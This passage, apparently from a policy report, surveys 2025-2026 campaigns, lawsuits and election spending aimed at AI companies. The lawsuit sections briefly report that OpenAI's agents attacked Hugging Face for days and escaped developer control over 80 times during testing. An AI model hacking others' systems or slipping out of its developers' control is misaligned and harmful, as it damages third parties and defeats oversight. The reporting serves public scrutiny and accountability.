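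Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. The SF Standard (2025) reports that Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet planned to continue. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

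Supporters of the strike thought Anthropic was a good target because many of its employees worry about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments among them. Critics replied that a hunger strike can't coerce a company unless the public is watching, and that in 2025 few people outside AI safety circles were. The strike helped to create organisers. Trazzi went on to help run Stop the AI Race, which marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco in early 2026. Futurism reports his claim that the march was the biggest AI safety protest in American history up to then.

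More people were paying attention when Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November 2026. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, explains that his main target was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and each version gets better at making the next. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) gives eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike:

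1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all its AI research and training, and spends at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within its borders.
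5. Callender decides that he could spend his time better on something else.
6. Somebody produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health passes limits that he set in advance.

Anthropic could meet only the first demand, the warning, without giving up its business. The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and mention the Hugging Face attack. The demand is well designed because anyone could check whether Anthropic had met it, and because Callender promised to take it to OpenAI next, so a concession would have moved the pressure from Anthropic to a rival. Anthropic had also told investors in its listing prospectus that AI could end humanity. But far more people see a product than read a prospectus, and a company with business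 customers has obvious reasons not to show them such a statement.

The strike is weak because Anthropic loses little by ignoring it. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes the argument that a strike of more than 40 days would be bad press for Anthropic. That is probably true, but the company had just sold shares to the public despite plenty of bad press. Anthropic didn't immediately answer Davis's request for comment. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. He was still there on 2 December, his tenth day, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

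On the eighth day of the strike, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model's training. Callender probably had little influence on that decision, because by then the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, which is hard to arrange in a week.

Pho notes that few AI safety advocates are ready for drastic measures, despite how urgent they say the danger is. Doubt that such measures would work explains this more simply than some critics' view that advocates don't really believe their own warnings. Someone who expects a catastrophe still has no reason to go on hunger strike or to jail if she thinks it won't help, and there is little evidence so far that it does.

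### Holding Google to a promise

In its most focused campaign, PauseAI asked for something Google had already promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies signed voluntary commitments on frontier safety. These included explaining how outsiders, such as governments and academics, took part in assessing the risks of their models. The wording was "how, if at all", so a company could technically comply by reporting that no outsiders had taken part.

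In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one in late April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. In June, PauseAI supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

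When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published safety information and named Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the outside groups that had examined the model. This was close to what PauseAI had asked for. The campaign probably deserves some credit, because it had a specific complaint, a written promise to cite and support from legislators. But journalists had also criticised the missing report, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect in August, so Google may have changed its practice mainly to satisfy European officials.

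The concession was also easy for Google to make, since it already used some outside testers and could meet much of the demand by naming them and publishing on time. The campaign may therefore have affected public knowledge of the tests more than the tests themselves. That knowledge is still useful because outsiders can ask a named tester what it was allowed to examine.

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog run by Tyler Johnston, works year-round, recording what AI companies have promised and looking for unannounced changes to their policies. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework. xAI published one in August. The company had always said it would produce a framework, so the criticism may have sped this up or made no difference.

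OpenAI reacted to the watchdog more forcefully. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing the company, it subpoenaed documents from several of its critics, including The Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. Johnston denied this and said that insurers later refused to cover the group. A large company can afford a legal dispute much more easily than a watchdog with a handful of staff, so the subpoenas may discourage other critics whatever OpenAI intended.

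The watchdog's records became more useful in January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The next month, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A complaint like this could now lead to a fine, whereas a year earlier it could only have embarrassed the company.

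### What worked for hens

Animal welfare groups have had much more success with corporate campaigns than AI safety groups have. Around 2015 they began asking many restaurants, supermarkets and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, often 2025. They usually started with a private request. If the company refused, they ran advertisements, organised protests at its shops and showed its customers footage of caged hens. When the company made a pledge, they ended the campaign, thanked it publicly and moved on to a competitor, which then had to explain why it couldn't do the same.

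McDonald's made its American cage-free pledge in September 2015, and by the end of 2016 most of the country's big grocery and fast-food chains had made one. The share of American laying hens that were cage-free rose from about 6 percent in 2015 to about 40 percent in 2024. State laws against cages account for some of that increase.

The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, reported in 2024 that companies had met 89 percent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2023. The coalition has an interest in showing that its campaigns work, and many of the largest American pledges weren't due until 2025. Kroger and Walmart both sell groceries to people who care a great deal about the price of eggs. Kroger replaced its goal of 100 percent cage-free eggs with one of 70 percent by 2030, and Walmart fell well short of its target.

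AI companies share some of the features that made food companies easy to pressure, but this depends heavily on the demand:

| | Cage-free eggs | Named outside tests before release | A halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for what the company gives up | Other eggs | The same model, perhaps a few weeks later | Only its older models |
| Cost of agreeing | A few cents an egg | Some staff time and a short delay | Possibly the whole business |
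| Exposure of the brand | High | High for ChatGPT, lower for products that businesses buy | The same |
| Customers' ability to switch | Easy | Easy for individuals, harder for businesses | The same |
| Outsiders' ability to check | Fairly good, from purchasing records | Good if the testers can speak freely | Poor without access to the company |

The demand for testing looks much like the demand for cage-free eggs. The demand for a halt differs in nearly every row, and the row on cost matters most. No restaurant had to close because it stopped buying eggs from caged hens. A halt could still be the right policy, but campaigners are unlikely to get one by embarrassing a company.

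The egg campaigners also mostly pressed the companies that bought eggs, because a farmer has no famous brand and may have just spent millions on cages. McDonald's could change suppliers, and the farmers then had to follow their largest customers. AI protesters have mostly targeted AI companies directly, but they could instead ask banks, hospitals and universities to buy only from AI companies that let independent groups test their models and publish the results. These customers have reputations to protect and can choose among several suppliers. But they buy finished products, so their pressure would do little about a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research.

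### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for regulation that serves itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

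The first accusation has good support in Anthropic's own publications. Davis reports that the company's prospectus described its technology as having passed a threshold that calls for precautions against recursive self-improvement. According to TechSpot, Anthropic said in June that its model Claude could carry out a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher. A defender could argue that if Anthropic expects its rivals to build self-improving systems anyway, it has reason to build them first and more carefully, but this is an argument for racing and doesn't refute the charge that Anthropic is racing.

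The charge that Anthropic quietly dropped its pledges is half right. It did drop its promise to pause regardless of its rivals, but "quietly" is unfair because it published the new policy and explained the reasons. Whether its lobbying is self-serving is harder to judge, since a rule can help the company that proposes it and still be a good rule. The conclusion that Anthropic is not safe is also less clear than it sounds, because most of the safety researchers who signed would say that no company is building frontier AI safely.

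More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who led the divestment movement. The heads of PauseAI, ControlAI and The Midas Project also signed, as did Charbel-Raphael Segerie of CeSIA, who does most of his work through private memos. His example shows that a group can play the inside game with a government while criticising a company in public.

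Other signers want AI to go faster. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, helped found a movement to accelerate technology, and George Hotz and several investors and executives from the open-source AI world have long opposed the kind of restrictions that PauseAI seeks. They object to Anthropic's warnings and lobbying, while the safety advocates object that it doesn't act on those warnings. Some signers also run businesses that compete with Anthropic or would gain from lighter rules. Their support made the statement more newsworthy, but it also meant that Anthropic could not satisfy everyone who signed, since slowing down and lobbying for a treaty would please the safety advocates and anger those who want faster development.

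Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that some groups had been afraid to sign. This is plausible because Anthropic grants access to evaluators, hires from safety groups and has staff who are becoming important donors. None of the evaluators that work inside Anthropic or OpenAI appears among the signers named on the statement's website. But evaluators have a good reason to stay out of such disputes, and outsiders can't distinguish a group that was afraid to sign from one that privately disagreed with the statement. Hendrycks also has a stake, as an organiser of the statement and a past adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. An anonymous survey of groups that declined invitations to sign would be better evidence than his word.

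The statement didn't stop or visibly damage the listing, which was the largest ever. That is a weak test of its influence, because investors usually place their orders before the day of a listing and care about safety mainly when it threatens profits. The statement may matter more to recruits. A researcher with two offers might take Anthropic's less seriously after seeing so many people she respects reject the company's main claim about itself. Anthropic's recruitment figures could show whether this has happened, but it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of the new share price.

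### The leaked bill

A month before the statement, critics won a small concession from Anthropic much more quickly. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

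This criticism had several advantages over the statement. It concerned particular sentences in a document that Anthropic could still change while giving up almost nothing. The company also needed safety advocates on its side, because a legislator who knows little about AI is much harder to persuade to support a safety bill when safety advocates oppose it. And critics had something to offer in return, since some of them might support a better draft.

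The leak combined the inside and outside games. Someone with access to a private document gave it to the press, directly or through someone else, and outsiders then made its contents embarrassing. Without the leak, advocates might have seen the clause only after members of Congress had agreed to it. But the result was a promise about one clause of a draft law. The promise didn't cover the licensing of evaluators or the test for blocking a model, which could matter more to catastrophic risk, and a new wording could still override state laws more precisely.

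### Does criticising Anthropic help its rivals?

Anthropic's defenders often say that attacking the most cautious company helps the least cautious. Customers, investors and researchers who give up on Anthropic may go to a company that takes safety less seriously. Other companies may also learn that safety promises mainly give critics something to accuse them of breaking. Baron and Diermeier's model gives the argument some support, since it predicts that activists will be harshest on the firms most likely to respond.

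Criticism of Anthropic could raise or lower total risk, depending on how much business it sends to a riskier rival and how much it gets Anthropic to reduce its own risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic creates 10 units of risk and a rival with the same amount of business creates 15, for a total of 25. If criticism drives a tenth of Anthropic's business to the rival, Anthropic's risk falls to 9 and the rival's rises to 16.5, so the total rises to 25.5. If the same criticism also gets Anthropic to cut its remaining risk by a tenth, to 8.1, the total is 24.6. The critics break even if Anthropic cuts its remaining risk by about 6 percent.

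Criticism is therefore more likely to backfire when it includes no demand that the company could meet. The complaint about the leaked bill identified a specific clause, but the MisAnthropic Statement contains no demand beyond rejecting Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". The statement could still do good by showing politicians that much of the field disagrees with Anthropic. Politicians who treat the company as the voice of AI safety may accept its draft laws too readily. If they trusted Anthropic a little less, that might do more for public safety than keeping a tenth of its customers from moving to OpenAI.

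The argument also assumes that people who leave Anthropic go to a worse company. Customers probably do, because they still need a model. Researchers can also go to governments, universities and independent evaluators. So far, there is little sign that customers have left in large numbers over safety. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) describes a different complaint, that Anthropic had interfered with competing AI projects. The article also describes critics who asked whether Anthropic's safeguards protected its commercial interests as well.

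It is better for safety advocates to judge every AI company by the same questions than to spare Anthropic for being better than its rivals. If they spared it, Anthropic would need only to stay slightly ahead of those rivals, however dangerous they became. Its promises would also be worth less, because nobody who cared would complain when it broke one. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel of experts graded seven AI companies on safety using the same questions, and Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute's president and its chair both signed the MisAnthropic Statement the following year, which is consistent with the institute having ranked Anthropic first.

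## Lawsuits against AI developers

Unlike a bad grade, a court ruling is legally binding on a company. A lawsuit can affect an AI developer in five ways. A court can order the company to stop doing something, or make it pay damages to people it has harmed or penalties to the state. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, a process called discovery in the United States. The company may agree to change its conduct in a settlement. Insurers and lenders may also charge it more if they expect further suits.

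### Why a future harm is hard to bring to court

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. She must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one, the defendant must have caused it, and a ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and campaigners who expected the government to intercept their calls lacked standing, because they couldn't show that the injury was "certainly impending". They had spent money to avoid surveillance, but the Court held that people can't create standing by paying to guard against a speculative harm.

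Someone suing to prevent a future AI catastrophe would struggle to meet any of the requirements for legal standing. Nearly everyone faces the same risk, so no plaintiff has a special grievance. Nor can anyone show which company would cause the catastrophe, or whether stopping that company would prevent it.

The threat of being sued after a catastrophe gives an AI developer far too little reason to be careful, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If it caused $15 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a tenth, and if it caused human extinction, no court would be left to award damages.

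### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, by arguing that a business broke them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

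- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- using or releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- using or releasing models that break into other people's computers
- using or releasing models that their developers could lose control of

The complaint about hacking has the firmest basis because breaking into computers is a crime. However, criminal laws usually require someone to act knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so the nonprofits need their other argument to challenge it, which is that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or use of property. Local governments in California made the same argument against lead paint makers, in litigation that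 began in 2000 and was settled for $305 million in 2019.

Much of the case relies on statements by the defendants' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". It also cites the prospectus Anthropic filed that same week, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are useful evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but much weaker evidence that any particular training run will cause harm. Sam Altman's 2015 remark about AI ending the world while producing "great companies" also sounds at least half like a joke.

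Standing may be a smaller obstacle than it appears, because California's courts don't have to apply the federal test. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The four nonprofits say they have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. They would still have to show that they did so because of these companies' conduct, not just to prepare for the suit.

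The order the nonprofits want, which would stop five companies from building new frontier models, is a bigger obstacle. A judge would have to define what counts as a new frontier model, find someone to check that the companies had complied, and accept that developers elsewhere would carry on. California's courts sometimes decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy, which they think legislators should decide. If the case took even a quarter as long as the lead paint litigation, the companies would have trained several more generations of models before it ended. The nonprofits would therefore need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the trial. Private plaintiffs who get one normally have to put up security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, and the security for halting model development at five of the world's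 richest companies could be enormous.

A judge might prefer a narrower order, such as a ban on testing models with hacking abilities in environments connected to the internet. That would be a real gain, but it would not affect most frontier training.

### Suits by the states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he wants money and a court order ending such risky testing. The suit uses the same law and the same idea of public nuisance, but it concentrates on what has already happened. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It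 also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming to test models in secure conditions.

An attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost any money, and can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum total depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted only 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

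Disclosure may matter more than the penalties. Bonta's office had already subpoenaed OpenAI, and says it received little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can punish a company for withholding evidence. If the court made the resulting documents public, they could help legislators and safety staff at other companies even if California lost. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. This is a reasonable argument for an industry-wide law, but it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI tested its models carelessly.

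Other states had first sued over harm to users and then asked for much broader restrictions. In June Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida then asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. In October eight more states sued (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

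| Plaintiff | Defendant | Main harm alleged | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | Harm to children, misleading claims about safety | No new models without independent guardrails, no minors on ChatGPT |
| Eight states, October | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Five companies | Hacking, loss of control and future catastrophe | No new frontier models |
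| California, 16 November | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and other losses of control | No testing of dangerous models without proper safeguards |

Judges usually want an order to fit the harm the plaintiff has proved. The eight states could win their penalties and still fail to get the order they seek on self-improving AI, because their evidence about conversations with teenagers has little to do with it. California's evidence matches its request much better.

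After Florida asked for its order, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. Florida's request may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had already paused some training that summer over the security incidents, and the court still hadn't ruled on Florida's motion in mid-November.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general have already changed how OpenAI is governed, without suing it. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business so that it could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. More than 60 California nonprofits asked Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025, the campaign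 Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, sent both offices a detailed legal argument against the change.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October. The nonprofit got about 26 percent of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit also kept the safety committee, which can halt a release.

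This is one of the clearest successes of outside pressure on an AI company, because OpenAI cited the talks as a reason. The nonprofits supplied arguments and public attention, and the attorneys general supplied a credible threat. They also asked for something OpenAI could accept while still raising its money, in line with the bargaining model. But the terms have obvious weaknesses. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, and the new structure didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack nine months later.

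Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for $150 billion, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the charity's original purpose. In March 2025 a judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, and in May 2026 a jury rejected the suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But the case brought out evidence about what the directors knew when they dismissed Altman, which outsiders had spent two years guessing at. Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written the board a 52-page memo before the dismissal, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. OpenAI used the same legal process to demand documents from its critics, so disclosure can hurt campaigners too.

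### What companies have paid for or changed

Families have had some success with suits over chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

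The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, and about a month later, in September 2025, the company introduced parental controls. In court, it denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and had been at risk long before he used it. Causation is hard to prove in such cases because many things contribute to a suicide. Whether free speech protections shield AI developers from liability isn't settled either. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a suit by a woman who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

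Both companies were also facing bad publicity and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were probably only one cause of these changes. Still, very few protests against AI companies have led to changes in products that people use every day.

The largest payment came from a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each. The Rio Times reports that the settlement got final approval in July 2026. A jury could have awarded up to $150,000 a book, more than $72 billion in total, which explains why Anthropic settled even though it had won on the main question of whether the training was lawful.

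Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to withdraw or retrain any model. It raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares, and the payment was less than 2 percent of that. Copyright law, unlike any safety law, sets damages for each violation, so the authors didn't have to prove how much money each of them had lost.

Legislators could make suits over AI accidents easier to win by adopting strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Kahn warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (2026) that strict liability might not work, could limit open-source AI, and could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a company that has to pay for every mistake its model makes in a hospital may prefer to run the medical service itself.

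Insurers could cover such payments for a yearly premium and charge safer companies less. So far they have mostly tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for new AI risks, far less than it might need. Several large insurers have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Investors seem less worried. A week after the nonprofits sued to stop Anthropic from building new models, the company raised its $81 billion.

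### Two Dutch climate cases

Courts have occasionally ordered large changes to prevent a future harm. In 2015 the environmental group Urgenda persuaded a Dutch court to order the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government had been on course for a cut of about 17 percent. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019, ruling that climate change threatened rights to life and family life that the state had a duty to protect. The government closed a coal power station early, and emissions in 2020 were about 25 percent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

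Another Dutch group, Milieudefensie, then used a similar argument against Shell. In 2021 a court ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from customers who burned its fuel. An appeal court reversed the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage a single company should cut. It also thought other companies might sell more fuel if Shell sold less. Milieudefensie has appealed to the Supreme Court.

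AI companies could use both of Shell's winning arguments. There is no agreed safe amount of AI development, and a rival could train the model that a court had forbidden. The American nonprofits have partly answered the second argument by suing five companies together, but developers in China could still train such a model. Urgenda had an easier task because the government had already accepted the science behind the 25 percent figure and had once set a higher target. The closest equivalent in AI is to hold a company to standards it has set for itself. California does some of this by accusing OpenAI of breaking its internal policies.

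### Could lawsuits make things worse?

If plaintiffs quote every warning a chief executive gives, executives may stop giving them. Publicly agreeing to be careful can also lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026, the heads of several companies backed Amodei's call to slow down. That same month, subscribers' lawyers accused four of the companies of illegally agreeing to do so, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

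There is little sign so far that lawsuits are making AI developers stay silent about the technology's dangers. Amodei published another long essay about them less than three weeks after the nonprofits used his words against him. Listed companies must also tell investors about serious risks, and California's suit shows that reassuring the public can be as legally risky as alarming it.

The effect on what employees write in private is more worrying. OpenAI now asks staff to write dissents before frontier training runs. A dissent could be valuable evidence for a plaintiff, so a company's lawyer might well advise keeping them short and vague. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Legislators could give internal dissents some of the same protection, though too much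 would hide the evidence that makes these suits useful.

Some campaigners also fear that a defeat would set a bad precedent. The damage would depend on which court ruled and why. A California trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and a dismissal for lack of standing would leave open whether the companies had broken the law. A published appeal ruling that frontier training can't be a public nuisance would be much worse, because every trial court in the state would have to follow it, including the one hearing Bonta's case. This is a good reason to want the courts to rule on California's suit first. A judge who has already held OpenAI responsible for an actual attack may also be more willing to consider a claim about one that hasn't happened.

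## Election spending and ballot measures on AI

People on both sides of the argument over AI rules have spent heavily to influence which legislators are elected to write them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The money came mainly from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First.

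### How the two networks raise and spend money

Super PACs mostly buy advertisements for or against candidates, and they must name their donors in filings to the Federal Election Commission. But many work alongside a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, and when the nonprofit gives them money, they have to name only the nonprofit. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, estimates that nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024.

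Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Public First Action's priorities include transparency about frontier models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts something stronger.

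Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can support a Trump loyalist in one state and a liberal in another. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Leading the Future gave $10 million to each of its two super PACs in the second quarter of 2026, while Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic one. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement in which Leading the Future's Republican super PAC praised a candidate as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement never mentioned AI, only technology investment that would help "defeat China", so any votes it won weren't votes for lighter AI regulation.

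Super PACs also spend to influence politicians who aren't in the race. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says Leading the Future is signaling that it will attack politicians who push for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First is signaling that it will defend them. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

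The threat of election spending is strongest against a legislator who acts alone. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against one New York candidate, Alex Bores, and had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough for two more campaigns of that size. If 40 members of Congress sponsored an AI bill together, each would have about a one in 20 chance of being a target. Safety advocates therefore have good reason to recruit sponsors in groups.

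### The main races

The figures below come from Stan, White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
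| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| San Francisco, House | Public First Action, more than $3 million for Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |

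Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, the favourite, whom the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed with $10 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but the winner also supported regulation, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the group didn't celebrate. Public First, which backed Bores, spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. Bores said the fight had drawn attention to AI.

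Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, defeated Connie Chan in November for Nancy Pelosi's seat, although Pelosi had endorsed Chan. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found that at least $18 million was spent supporting Wiener and $5 million supporting Chan. Without Public First Action's $3 million, Wiener's side would still have outspent Chan's by about three to one. Wiener wants a strong federal regulator and compulsory testing and audits, but as Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, a first-term member is not guaranteed power over AI policy.

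In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a seat few had expected Republicans to lose. But Democrats won nearly everywhere that night. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought they might end up with 56 Senate seats, and concluded that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Billionaires who spent heavily for reasons unrelated to AI also lost, according to Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*.

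Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives more weight to AI. It had scored members of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". That proves little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too, even if AI had not affected the vote.

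### Why the totals differ

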